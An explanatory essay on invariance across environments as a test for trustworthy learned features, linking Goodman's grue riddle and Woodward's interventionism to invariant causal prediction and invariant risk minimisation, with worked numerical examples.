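# Invariance across environments as a test of which learned features can be trusted to generalise

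## The problem: many features fit the same data

Invariance across environments is a proposed test for deciding which patterns in past data to trust in new cases. It comes from machine learning, where a computer model learns from examples to predict one thing from another, such as a disease from an X-ray. Many patterns in the examples usually predict equally well, but some of them fail on data from another hospital or a later year. To find the patterns that will last, a researcher collects data under several conditions and keeps those whose relation to the outcome is the same in all of them. The test resembles the philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation, which says that a relationship is explanatory only if it continues to hold when someone deliberately changes the system. It also raises the question in ethics of whether a pattern in moral judgement that turned up in every culture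 would thereby be shown to reflect something real.

This problem is older than machine learning. Its best-known form is a puzzle about emeralds by the American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998), who called it the new riddle of induction.

### Goodman's riddle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* compares two inferences. One piece of copper that conducts electricity is some reason to think that all copper does, but one man in a room who is a third son is no reason to think that every man in the room is. Both inferences have the same grammatical form, so form cannot explain why only the first is good. Goodman showed that the evidence cannot explain it either.

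Suppose that a gemmologist has examined a great many emeralds, all of them before some future moment *t*, and has found every one green. Goodman introduces a new word, "grue":

> *x* is grue if and only if *x* is examined before *t* and is green, or *x* is not examined before *t* and is blue.

An emerald does not have to change colour to be grue. A grue emerald that stays in the ground until after *t* has been blue all along. But a stone examined before *t* is grue exactly when it is green, so every green emerald in the gemmologist's notebook is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both imply that each stone examined so far would look green, so by Bayes's rule the observations leave the odds between the two hypotheses unchanged. Yet they predict different colours for an emerald first examined after *t*, green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

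Goodman called a predicate projectible when people may reasonably extend its observed regularities to unobserved cases. "Green" seems projectible, while "grue" seems to group cases in a contrived way, so that its past fit gives no reason to extend it. It is hard to say what makes the two predicates different.

Goodman argued that "grue" can't be rejected just because its definition mentions a time. He introduced a second word, "bleen", which applies to things examined before *t* that are blue and to things not so examined that are green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to define "green" as applying to things examined before *t* that are grue and to things not so examined that are bleen. Each language has to mention a time to define the other's words, so whether a definition mentions one depends on which words the speaker starts with. Mentioning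 a time isn't always a fault, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* gives the example of occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang, a concept that can figure in good hypotheses in cosmology.

Choosing the simplest hypothesis has the same problem. "All emeralds are green" looks simpler than its rival, but *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) reports Goodman's answer that what counts as simple depends on the language. In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Scorzato (2025) shows that any theory can be written as Ξ = 0 by folding all its hypotheses into one specially defined symbol Ξ, so every theory is equally simple if simplicity is measured by counting hypotheses. Scorzato thinks the solution is to define simplicity together with what people can measure directly, but grants that no solution has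 wide acceptance seventy years after Goodman's book.

Goodman's own answer was that when two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, we should prefer the one whose predicate is better entrenched. "Green" is better entrenched than "grue" because people have used it, and other words for the same things, in many past predictions, and have hardly ever used "grue". This describes what people do, but leaves open whether the habit is more than an accident of history.

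As Buckner (2020) recounts in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, W. V. Quine held that evolution fitted human senses to respond to properties that helped our ancestors survive, which gives us a defeasible reason to trust the similarities that strike us as natural. That reason may be enough for the colour of emeralds, but it is much weaker for a quantity that a computer has calculated from a million pixels, that may have no name in any language, and that our ancestors never had to notice.

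### Cows, camels and learned features

A learned feature is a quantity that a trained model computes from its input and uses to predict the target variable, *Y*.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a training method built on the invariance test, explains the problem with a thought experiment. A network learns to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows are in green pastures and most of the camels are in deserts. The network then fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it reduced its training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

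Animal shape and background colour both predict the target, which is the animal's name. If every training cow stands on grass and every training camel on sand, both features fit every training picture, just as "green" and "grue" both fit every emerald examined so far. Their predictions differ only for kinds of picture missing from the training set, such as a cow on a beach, which corresponds to the first emerald examined after *t*. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, note that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the training procedure finds.

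According to *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019), learning theory chooses between features that fit the same data by applying Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation compatible with the data. With cows and camels, this principle may well favour the wrong feature. A large patch of green is easier to detect than the outline of a cow from any angle, and Arjovsky and colleagues warn that training procedures which favour simple solutions will therefore tend to favour the background.

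The failure illustrated by the cow and the camel also occurs in practice. Bell and Wang describe a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. One network had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, so its position gave information about how common pneumonia was at the hospital but not about the patient's lungs.

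People usually call a correlation of this kind spurious, but they do not all mean the same thing. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal and comes from chance or a third variable. Machine-learning researchers seldom use that definition. Bell and Wang examined 287 papers and found it in 12 (4 per cent), while in 126 (44 per cent) the criterion was whether the correlation generalises to unseen data. Other criteria were whether it was relevant to the task, whether a human would use it and whether it did harm, and many papers mixed these criteria. Arjovsky and colleagues belong to the largest group, and their usage applies from here on: a spurious correlation predicts the target in the data at hand, but there is no expectation that it will hold when conditions change.

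One proposed way to tell in advance which features will generalise is to look at where the data came from. An environment is a source or condition of data collection, such as a hospital, a country or an experimental setting, with its own joint distribution of inputs and target. In the thought experiment, 80 per cent of the cows photographed in one country stand in green pastures, and 90 per cent of those in another. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but its strength varies, which suggests that it may not hold elsewhere. Researchers commonly pool and shuffle their data before training, which removes the information about which correlations differed between sources.

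### Three properties called invariance

The phrase "stays the same across environments" is still ambiguous. Suppose each country supplies as many camels as cows, and camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass, which is 80 per cent of the time in the first country and 90 per cent in the second.

In one sense of the word, a feature is invariant if it has the same distribution everywhere. Background colour is invariant in this sense, because the share of green pictures is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 in the first country and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 in the second. If the second country had sent in more cows than camels, animal shape would not have been invariant, since cow shapes would have been more common there. So a test for this kind of invariance can accept background colour, the bad feature, and reject animal shape, the good one. Arjovsky and colleagues criticise methods that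 force a model's features to have matching distributions, because the distribution of a good feature can change from place to place.

We can also test whether the distribution of the target given the feature, P(*Y* | feature), is the same in every environment. A weaker and more common version requires only that the average, E[*Y* | feature], be the same. Background colour fails this test because a green picture shows a cow with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. Shape passes if the detector identifies shapes correctly, because a cow-shaped animal is a cow in both countries, whatever the mix of animals. A useless feature can also pass. Half the pictures in each country show cows and half show camels, so a feature that ignores the picture has the same relation to the target in both. The test must therefore require predictive power as well as stability.

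The most demanding property is that the relation survives interventions. An intervention changes one variable from outside the system and leaves the other mechanisms as they were. If the pasture in a photograph is replaced with sand, the animal is still a cow, and its shape still predicts its label, but the background no longer does. This requirement is stricter than the comparison of countries because it also covers changes that nobody has made yet. If cows had stood on grass exactly 80 per cent of the time in both countries, and the proportions for camels had also been the same in both, background colour would have passed the comparison, but a change of scenery would still have broken its link to the label.

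What follows is mainly about stability of the target given the feature, and "invariant feature" on its own means a feature with this stability. A researcher can check for it from existing records alone. Whether it is also evidence of stability under intervention depends on how the environments came to differ.

### What "tracks something real" can mean

At a minimum, saying that a feature generalises means that it predicts reliably in new conditions. Bell and Wang give the example of the correlation between the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Neither affects the other, but both depend on the phase of the moon, so someone who measured the light could forecast the tides fairly well for as long as the moon kept its course. They also caution that no pattern holds under every possible distribution of data, so a claim that a feature generalises is incomplete unless researchers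 specify the conditions, which they rarely do.

A stronger meaning is that the feature corresponds to a cause or mechanism. Moonlight fails this standard because it can predict the tides but does not cause them. It can be very hard to tell whether a learned feature meets the standard or is only predictive. Buckner discusses adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that people notice nothing while a network changes its answer. In the best-known example, a network labels a panda a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Many researchers attributed these errors to noise that the network had memorised. Then Ilyas and colleagues (2019) trained networks only on adversarial images and found that they classified new, natural images well, so the features that people could not see were predictive. Buckner argues that this does not show that the features are part of the world's structure.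 They could be artefacts of the method, as a lens flare is an artefact of the camera, and artefacts can also be useful for prediction.

The strongest meaning is that the feature corresponds to a fact that does not depend on anyone's opinion. A feature can have causes and effects without meeting this standard. A banknote's value has ordinary causes and effects, for example, but the note is worth something only because people treat it as valuable. Goodman rejected this stronger claim quite generally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that the world does not come already sorted into kinds, and that people sort it through their descriptions. He could therefore call "green" projectible without accepting that green things form a kind independently of those descriptions.

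The choice between these meanings makes little practical difference for cows. Strictly, the model learns to predict what people call the animal, because people supplied the labels, but whether an animal is a cow doesn't depend on what people call it. The choice matters much more in ethics, where the target is normally somebody's judgement that an act is wrong. A feature could predict that judgement in every country, and even cause it, without the act being wrong independently of what anyone thinks. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them, so a realist who appeals to invariance needs the strongest meaning.

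Invariance raises three questions. If the relation between a feature and its target is the same across a set of environments, what else must we assume to conclude that it will hold in other environments? What else must we assume to conclude that the feature is a cause of the target? And if the target is a moral judgement, could the stability of the relation be evidence of a moral fact?

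## Conceptual analysis: does invariance rule out grue?

Woodward (2000) developed his account of invariance in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* to solve a problem about biology, psychology and economics, but it also seems to offer an answer to Goodman. If "all emeralds are green" would remain true under some change that would make "all emeralds are grue" false, we would have a reason to project "green" that doesn't depend on which words people happen to have used.

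### Interventions and invariance

Many philosophers have held that to explain something is to derive it from a law of nature, and that a law has no exceptions. But most generalisations in economics and biology have exceptions, and most of us still believe that economists and biologists sometimes explain things. Woodward proposes instead that a relationship between *X* and *Y* is explanatory if it shows how *Y* would change if something changed *X*, so that in principle we could use *X* to control *Y*.

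A lot then depends on how we change *X*. Falling atmospheric pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings storms, so the reading predicts storms without causing them. If we lowered the reading by lowering the pressure in the whole region, a storm would follow, and we might wrongly conclude that barometers cause storms. Woodward suggests using a random number generator to choose a high or low reading, then nailing the dial at that reading. The reading no longer depends on the pressure, so its correlation with storms disappears.

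The nail is an intervention. In Woodward's definition, a process *I* is an intervention on *X* with respect to *Y* if it meets four conditions:

- *I* changes *X*, and the change in *X* is entirely due to *I*.
- According to the generalisation under test, this change in *X* makes a difference to *Y*.
- *I* affects *Y*, if at all, only through *X*, and leaves the workings of *Y*'s other causes alone. A drug trial breaks this condition if patients learn that they are getting the drug and recover because they have become hopeful.
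- *I* is not correlated with other causes of *Y*, apart from those on the route from *I* through *X* to *Y*. A drug trial breaks this condition if the healthier patients get the drug.

A natural process that meets the conditions counts as an intervention even if nobody carries it out, as in a natural experiment. The definition uses causal words, so it can't reduce causation to something else. But it presupposes only facts about causal relationships other than the one between *X* and *Y*, such as whether *I* affects *Y* other than through *X*.

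A generalisation is invariant if it would continue to hold as other things change. Woodward's example of a generalisation that holds under changes to background conditions is that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 are dimes, which would remain true if Mars were somewhere else or China had different leaders. Any accidental truth remains true under some background changes, so this kind of invariance shows little. Intervening on the variables in the generalisation itself is more informative. A penny put into Clinton's pocket does not become a dime, so being in the pocket does not explain why a coin is a dime. By contrast, if we heat a gas in a rigid container, the pressure rises as the ideal gas law predicts, and we can also use the law to calculate what the pressure would have been at another temperature.

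In Woodward's view, every explanation must answer a question of this kind about how things would have been different. He borrows an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, in which a Mr Jones regularly takes birth control pills. No man who takes them gets pregnant, so we can validly deduce that Jones will not. The generalisation has no exceptions, but it doesn't explain why Jones avoids pregnancy, because he would not have become pregnant without the pills either.

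A generalisation can count as invariant even if it fails under some interventions. The economist Trygve Haavelmo observed in 1944 that a driver on a flat, dry road could measure how a car's speed depends on the position of the gas pedal. This relation is enough for driving at a chosen speed, but it changes on a hill, in a headwind or after a mechanic has cleaned the spark plugs, and it fails if someone presses the pedal hard enough to break it. The engineering principles behind the car hold under nearly all of these changes. Woodward therefore counts them as more invariant than the pedal relation, and as giving a deeper explanation of the car's speed.

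He prefers invariance to lawhood mainly because the pedal relation still explains the speed within its limits. The relation doesn't fit well into a division of all generalisations into laws and accidents, since it breaks down too easily to be a law but, unlike an accidental generalisation, can be used to control the speed. Much of what economists and biologists know seems to be like this.

We can easily rank two generalisations when one holds under every change that the other does, and under more. Often neither does, and then Woodward relies on judgements about which changes matter in a given field. Economists care a great deal about changes in what people know and expect. From the middle of the nineteenth century to the middle of the twentieth, unemployment in many Western countries was low when inflation was high, a relation known as the Phillips curve. According to an influential criticism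 by Robert Lucas, a government that raised inflation to create jobs would change what employers and workers expected, and unemployment would return to its old level. If Lucas was right, the relation would have failed under intervention even though it appeared in many countries, and a researcher who compared only their historical records could have mistaken it for one that a government could use.

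Woodward says that scientists base their judgements about which changes matter on experience of which sorts of relationship survived which sorts of change. This reliance on the past causes difficulties in the case of grue.

### The traditional way to exclude grue

Philosophers traditionally tried to keep "grue" out of science by requiring that laws contain only "purely qualitative" predicates, with no essential reference to particular objects, places or times. Woodward rejects this requirement. If Clinton's pocket had been magical and had turned any coin put into it on that day into a dime, the generalisation about his coins would have been invariant, although it names a man and a date.

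Woodward's more realistic example is Aristotle, who is often said to have thought it a law that freely falling objects move towards the centre of the earth. Aristotle was wrong, but Woodward does not think he was confused about what a law is, since objects might have turned out to fall towards one special place. Similarly, if the Phillips curve had held up under government intervention in the United States between 1870 and 1970 and at no other time, economists could have used it to explain a fall in unemployment in 1915.

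An interventionist who follows Woodward cannot dismiss "grue" on the grounds that its definition mentions *t*. They have to show that the grue generalisation would break down under some relevant change, and it isn't obvious which one.

One candidate intervention is to change whether a stone is an emerald. But Woodward doubts that we have any coherent idea of changing a raven into a trout, and he holds that without such an idea there is no intervention. The idea of turning a particular ruby into an emerald is hardly clearer. The claim that traces of chromium make emeralds green avoids this problem, because a chemist who grows emeralds in a laboratory can vary the amount of chromium and observe the colour. But every stone she inspects before *t* has been examined, so whatever makes it green also makes it grue. "Chromium makes emeralds grue" therefore passes all her experiments as well. To separate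 the two claims, we have to consider changing the other ingredient of "grue", whether anyone examined the stone.

### Jackson and Godfrey-Smith on examination

Frank Jackson proposed this in 1975. According to lecture slides from the Oxford Philosophical Society, he used a simplified definition of "grue" that leaves out the date and refers only to whether anyone has examined the thing.

Lobsters illustrate Jackson's condition. Suppose every lobster a diner has seen was red because someone had cooked it. If he knows they would not have been red uncooked, he can't conclude that the lobsters in the sea are red. In general, suppose all the *F*s we have examined are *G* and share a further property *H* that other *F*s lack. If we know that the examined *F*s would not have been *G* without *H*, they don't support the conclusion that the others are *G*. For emeralds, *H* is being examined. A green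 emerald that we have examined would still have been green if nobody had examined it. It would then have been unexamined and green, and so not grue. The condition therefore rules out "grue" but not "green".

We can write this as an invariance test. Let *C* be +1 for a green stone and −1 for a blue one, and let *E* be +1 for a stone examined before *t* and −1 for any other stone. Then the product

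*R* = *C* × *E*

is +1 for a grue stone and −1 for a bleen one. Every stone in the notebook has *E* = +1, so *R* and *C* are equal throughout. Jackson in effect asks us to change *E* to −1 and leave the stone otherwise alone. *C* then keeps its value, while *R* changes sign. Examined and unexamined stones are two environments, and Jackson projects a predicate only if it would still have applied to the sampled stones had they been in the other environment.

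The condition is too weak. Goodman also described "emeroses", a class made up of observed emeralds and unobserved roses. Every observed emerose is green and would have been green unobserved, but it would be unreasonable to conclude that all emeroses are green, since the rest are roses. The condition doesn't rule out this inference because it covers only the projected property, being green, and observation also determines which things count as emeroses. Jackson and Robert Pargetter revised the condition in 1980 to require that both the projected property and membership in the class be independent of observation.

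Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 2003 that the fault in the grue inference is one scientists already know how to avoid. Someone who studies a sample to learn about a population tries to keep her way of collecting and inspecting the sample from affecting what she finds. She can't do this with "grue", because whether a green stone counts as grue depends on whether anyone has inspected it. Cameron, in *Randomness and Mr. Goodman's Paradox*, makes a similar diagnosis and concludes that any sample we could encounter would be biased with respect to "grue".

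This is also an invariance test, but it compares groups of stones, whereas Jackson asks what would have happened to a single stone. If all emeralds are green, the share that are grue is 100 per cent among examined emeralds and zero among the rest, while the share that are green is 100 per cent in both groups. A machine-learning researcher can make a similar comparison between two hospitals because she has records from both, but the gemmologist has no records of unexamined stones.

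Some contrived predicates pass both versions of the test. Israel Scheffler suggested replacing "examined" with a list. Suppose that the gemmologist has examined 999 emeralds and numbered them. Call a stone list-grue if it is one of those 999 and green, or is not one of them and blue. If nobody had examined emerald 17, it would still have been emerald 17 and green, and therefore list-grue. Projecting list-grue still leads to the absurd prediction that the thousandth emerald is blue, but changing *E* no longer exposes the problem. Robert Schwartz used this case against Godfrey-Smith, arguing that it contains no confounding property. Nor can anyone intervene to make emerald 17 a different stone, and a test that works by changing things can't detect a contrivance that depends on something unchangeable.

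### The defender's reply

Even with ordinary "grue", someone who projects it can refuse Jackson's counterfactual. She can say that if nobody had examined this emerald, it would have been grue, and so it would have been blue. For a green emerald that someone examined before *t*, the two positions are mirror images:

| | As things are | If unexamined, on the usual view | If unexamined, on the grue defender's view |
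|---|---|---|---|
| Is it green? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is it grue? | Yes | No | Yes |

On the defender's view, *R* stays fixed and *C* changes sign, so "grue" is the invariant predicate. The notebook can't be used to tell which view is right, because it records no unexamined stones. In *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, Warren (2021) argues that the symmetry is an illusion and considers two readings of the defender's claim.

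She might mean it as a factual claim that a stone's colour depends on whether anyone examines it. Adina Roskies used this possibility against Jackson, whose condition requires us to know that an emerald would not have been grue if nobody had examined it. She argued that any way of coming to know this begs the question against someone who believes the opposite. Warren replies that we know it from our general theory of the natural world, which scientists built up over a long time by observation, induction and inference to the best explanation. Unless everything is always open to dispute, we may rely on that theory when somebody presents a new predicate.

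This seems right as advice to a gemmologist, who has good reason to think that observing stones does not change their colour. It is less satisfactory as an answer to Goodman, because the theory itself rests on observations made before *t*. *Projectibility and Science* (Hatef, 2024) describes the circle that results when we expect to learn from science which predicates are projectible, but scientists reason inductively and so must already have distinguished projectible predicates from others. Hatef's solution relies on philosophical arguments that scientific kinds are real, and he concedes that it would also be circular if those arguments depended on induction.

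Woodward's paper may contain the best candidate for a background theory that excludes "grue". Physicists expect fundamental laws to stay the same under a shift in time. A rule that gave emeralds one colour if someone first examined them before *t* and another otherwise would violate this requirement, because moving everything a year later would change the rule. But Woodward insists that the requirement rests on an empirical discovery. All the evidence for that discovery comes from before *t*, so it fits the hypothesis that laws are the same at all times just as well as the hypothesis that they are the same at all times up to *t*.

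Alternatively, the defender might agree with us about every physical fact and disagree only about counterfactuals. Philosophers commonly evaluate a counterfactual by considering the possible situations most similar to the actual one. Christopher Dorst points out that a grue speaker could have a different idea of similarity. She thinks grue things look alike, so for her the most similar situation in which the emerald is unexamined is one in which it is still grue. Warren answers that a person who used "similar" in this way would no longer mean what we mean by it. He adds that her usage would put her at a practical disadvantage. If *t* was the start of 2020, she would infer that an emerald first observed after that date is blue, then look at it and find that it is green.

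The example refutes that version of "grue", but only because its *t* has passed. Warren says the same thing will happen each time if the defender moves the date to 2021 and then to 2022. To get this result, he assumes that the defender agrees with us about all the particular physical facts, which must include the colours of emeralds nobody has yet seen. Without that assumption, we would be expecting her next prediction to fail because her earlier ones did, which is another projection from past to future.

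Some philosophers accept less than a refutation. Samir Okasha holds that whether an inductive inference is warranted depends on the reasoner's background beliefs, so a person who believed the mirror-image counterfactuals would be warranted in projecting "grue". A University of Notre Dame handout gives a related version of Jackson's condition, discussed by R. M. Sainsbury, which also depends on what the reasoner has good reason to believe. On this approach, the counterfactual test connects our beliefs about examination with our beliefs about colour, but it does not settle where the beliefs about examination should come from.

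### Choosing the variables

Woodward's account has a related difficulty. An intervention changes the value of a variable, and his definition takes the variables as given. If "grue" may be a variable, Goodman's question arises again for causal claims. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, argues that the account lacks effective constraints on its variables. She discusses a different use of the account, which is to show that the relatively abstract explanations of biology or economics are sometimes better than detailed physical ones. Without better constraints, she says, the account either gives no grounds for preferring the abstract explanations or goes too far in favouring them.

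Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, examines a grue-like problem in choosing causal variables. He builds on a 2007 result by Peter Spirtes, who showed that two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well, with a translation between them. This suggests that no set is the correct one. Eberhardt extends the result to linear structural equation models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus an error term. He then asks how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler causal systems, could help a researcher choose a set.

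In a 2016 paper, Woodward accepts that different variables can lead researchers to different causal conclusions, but argues that some choices are better than others for causal analysis. One of several criteria he defends is that manipulating a variable should have unambiguous effects. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* discusses a standard example of a variable that fails this criterion, total cholesterol, which combines kinds of cholesterol that affect the heart differently. A doctor could raise it by the same amount in two ways and get different results, so "the effect of raising total cholesterol" is not well defined.

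"Grue" appears to have the same defect. We can stop a green, examined emerald from being grue by painting it blue, which changes the light it reflects. We could also have prevented it from being grue by leaving it in the ground, which would not have changed its colour. So the effect of making a stone not grue depends on how we do it. But *R* = *C* × *E* implies that *C* = *R* × *E*, and a defender who takes *R* and *E* as her basic variables can make the same complaint about "green", since on her view we can change a stone's *C* either by changing its *R* or by changing whether anyone examines it. We think she is wrong about the second way, because we believe that examining a stone does not change its colour.

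Woodward also prefers variables that give a sparse causal picture, with few connections between them. On the usual view, examination changes *R* but not *C*, so only the diagram of *R* and *E* needs an arrow, and sparseness favours "green". On the defender's view, examination changes *C* but not *R*, so sparseness favours "grue". We therefore cannot use either criterion to choose a vocabulary until we have decided what examination does to a stone.

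Another criterion is stability. Other things being equal, a researcher should choose variables whose causal relations persist when conditions change. This criterion applies the invariance test to the variables themselves, so it can use only changes that somebody has made or has good reason to predict.

These criteria are still useful, because most bad variables are not like "grue". Total cholesterol fails under manipulations that doctors can carry out. A learned feature that mixed an animal's shape with the colour of its background would fail similarly, since changing either would change the feature, but only changing the shape would affect what the animal is. Researchers who can make the relevant changes can find such variables and replace them. The criteria do not help with a variable that has behaved exactly like a good one under every change made so far, unless we already have a theory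 we can use to predict how the two would behave differently.

### Cartwright's theorems

If we have good variables, and a relation between two of them has survived intervention, it seems natural to conclude that one causes the other. In 2003 the philosopher Nancy Cartwright complained that people generally either assumed this or supported it with examples, and that they defined the key terms only loosely. She gave two sets of explicit definitions of intervention, invariance and a correct causal claim. She then used assumptions that she regards as natural and relatively uncontroversial to prove two sets of theorems, which show that invariance is a mark of causality when we interpret these concepts appropriately.

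The inference for one pair of variables shows what sort of assumption is necessary. Suppose that *Y* changes whenever an intervention *I* changes *X*. Woodward's third condition rules out that *I* reached *Y* by another route, and his fourth rules out that *I* happened to accompany some other cause of *Y*. If lasting associations do not arise without any causal connection, the remaining explanation is that *X* causes *Y*. So we have to assume this principle about associations and also that *I* met the conditions. The second assumption is a substantial claim about the other causes of *Y*, including unmeasured ones.

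Kawalec (2013), in *Cartwright’s Approach to Invariance under Intervention*, raises doubts about both directions of Cartwright's first theorem. One direction is that a correct causal claim will be invariant. Kawalec argues that this fails for a class of cases if we permit only the more restricted interventions that a procedure for discovering causes seems to allow. The other direction, which anyone using invariance as a test needs, is that an invariant claim will be causally correct. Kawalec objects that the proof relies heavily on modelling assumptions that are difficult to validate in practice, and that researchers often support these assumptions with independent evidence.

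A researcher with records from several hospitals may find such assumptions even harder to justify. She has not intervened on anything, so she must also argue that the differences between the hospitals can substitute for interventions.

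## Theorems: when invariance picks out the causes

A researcher with records from several hospitals needs to know which assumptions would let her treat the differences between hospitals as interventions. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) set out such assumptions in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* and based a statistical method on them called invariant causal prediction (ICP).

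### Searching for the causes

ICP is meant for someone who has measured a target *Y* and a list of variables *X*₁ to *Xₚ* that might cause it, but doesn't know which of them do. The central assumption is that one equation holds in every environment:

*Y* = *μ* + *γ*₁*X*₁ + … + *γₚXₚ* + *ε*

*S\** is the set of variables with non-zero coefficients. In every environment, the coefficients are the same, and the noise *ε*, which stands for everything else that affects *Y*, has the same distribution and is independent of the variables in *S\**. The distribution of the variables may change in any way between environments.

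Peters and colleagues deliberately state this assumption without the word "causality" and connect it to causes in a separate proposition. Suppose that a system of linear equations without feedback loops generates the data, that no hidden variable affects both *Y* and its causes, and that the environments differ because of interventions on variables other than *Y*. Then the direct causes of *Y* satisfy the assumption. Unlike the nailing of Woodward's barometer, these interventions may disturb several variables at once, and the researcher need not know which ones. But the interventions must not change how *Y* responds to its causes.

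ICP tests whether each subset of the measured variables, including the empty set, has the same relation to *Y* in all environments. In the linear case, the test compares regression coefficients and the spread of the residuals. More generally, a subset passes if the distribution of *Y* given its variables is the same in every environment.

Suppose that smoking causes a lung disease and the disease causes coughing. In hospital A 20 per cent of patients smoke, and in hospital B 40 per cent do. In both hospitals 30 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of non-smokers have the disease, and 80 per cent of patients with the disease cough, compared with 20 per cent of the others. With two candidate variables there are four sets to test:

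| What we know about a patient | Chance of disease, hospital A | Chance of disease, hospital B | Does the set pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14% | 18% | No |
| Smokes | 30% | 30% | Yes |
| Coughs | 39% | 47% | No |
| Smokes and coughs | 63% | 63% | Yes |

Smoking alone passes, but so does smoking together with coughing, even though coughing is an effect of the disease. ICP therefore keeps only the variables that belong to every set that passes, which here leaves smoking.

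If the test accepts *S\**, any variable common to all the accepted sets must be in *S\**, because *S\** is one of them. A test at the 5 per cent level accepts *S\** at least 95 per cent of the time. So ICP has at least a 95 per cent chance of selecting no variable outside *S\**, however the test performs on the other sets.

However, ICP often misses genuine causes. If the two hospitals had the same share of smokers, the disease would be equally common in both and the empty set would pass. ICP would then name no causes, because no variable belongs to the empty set. The same happens when all the data come from one environment. Peters and colleagues prove that ICP can in principle find every direct cause if, for example, an experimenter runs a separate experiment for each variable other than *Y*, fixing that variable at a value different from its usual average.

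They also show why the value matters. Let *Y* be the sum of two causes and some noise, where the second cause is the negative of the first plus its own noise. Each cause has mean zero, and the parts they share cancel in *Y*. If the two causes' noise terms have the same distribution, fixing either cause at zero leaves the distribution of *Y* unchanged. The empty set therefore passes the invariance test, and ICP finds neither cause.

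In simulations with 100 settings and 1,000 data sets for each, ICP named a false cause at most 5 per cent of the time, as intended, while every rival method did so at least 40 per cent of the time in some settings. ICP was the best method for finding the exact set of causes in only 23 settings, while a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise was best in 54.

### What can count as an environment

The guarantee also depends on how the researcher divides up her data. Peters and colleagues allow her to split a single data set into artificial environments, but only by a variable that the target does not affect, directly or indirectly. A variable whose value was settled before the target's meets this condition.

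Hospitals can easily break this rule. Suppose doctors refer 90 per cent of people with the lung disease to a specialist hospital, and only 10 per cent of people without it. Smoking still raises the risk of disease as much as before, but the share of smokers with the disease is 79 per cent at the specialist hospital and about 5 per cent elsewhere. The test therefore rejects smoking, the real cause, because the disease affected which environment each patient was in.

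Biologists who delete genes know which interventions separate their environments, which people who compare hospitals or countries rarely do. Peters and colleagues applied ICP to measurements of 6,170 yeast genes, using 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. When they looked for the causes of a gene's activity, they could leave out any strain in which that gene was deleted. For one gene, activity varied much more among the altered strains than in ordinary yeast, which rules out the empty set. Once they accounted for a second gene's activity, they could no longer detect a difference.

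If the assumptions fail, the direct causes may not pass the test. Often no other set of variables passes either, and ICP then names no causes, which is uninformative but not wrong. Sometimes a wrong set does pass, and ICP may then name variables that are not direct causes. Peters and colleagues show that under some further assumptions, these variables will, with high probability, still be indirect causes of *Y*. They also suggest a way to tolerate a few environments in which something has interfered with *Y* itself, if the researcher can put a limit on how many there are.

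### A worked example

ICP has two features that make it hard to use on photographs. Twenty variables already have more than a million subsets, and a photograph has many thousands of pixels. Nor is any single pixel a plausible cause of anything a researcher wants to predict. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to avoid both problems, and introduced it with an example that is small enough to work out by hand:

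*X*₁ = noise with variance *σ*²

*Y* = *X*₁ + noise with variance *σ*²

*X*₂ = *Y* + noise with variance 1

*X*₁ causes *Y*, and *Y* causes *X*₂. The noise terms are independent and have mean zero. *σ*² is 10 in the first training environment and 20 in the second. The task is to predict *Y* from *X*₁, *X*₂ or both, using the linear rule with the smallest average squared error.

| Variables used | Coefficients when *σ*² = 10 | Coefficients when *σ*² = 20 | Squared error in each |
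|---|---|---|---|
| *X*₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| *X*₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 and 0.976 |
| *X*₁ and *X*₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.909 and 0.952 |

The coefficient on *X*₁ alone is 1 in both environments because *Y* is *X*₁ plus unrelated noise. The coefficient on *X*₂ alone is *σ*²/(*σ*² + ½), which changes with *σ*². With both variables, the best predictor is a weighted average of two noisy readings of *Y*, with more weight on the more accurate one. The error variance is *σ*² for *X*₁ and 1 for *X*₂, so the weights are 1/(*σ*² + 1) on *X*₁ and *σ*²/(*σ*² + 1) on *X*₂.

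The rule that uses *X*₁, the cause, has more than ten times the squared training error of either rule that uses *X*₂. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training on pooled data, gives *X*₁ a weight of 0.0625 and *X*₂ a weight of 0.9375 if the two environments supply equal amounts of data. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine a new environment in which someone sets *X*₂ to a million. *Y* is unaffected and stays within a few units of zero, but the ERM rule predicts about 937,500. Among linear rules, only *Y* = *X*₁ has bounded error whatever values *X*₁ and *X*₂ are set to.

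Concentrating on the harder training environment does not help much. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, minimising the worst error across the training environments amounts to minimising some weighted average of their errors. In this example, minimising any such average gives *X*₂ a weight between 0.909 and 0.952.

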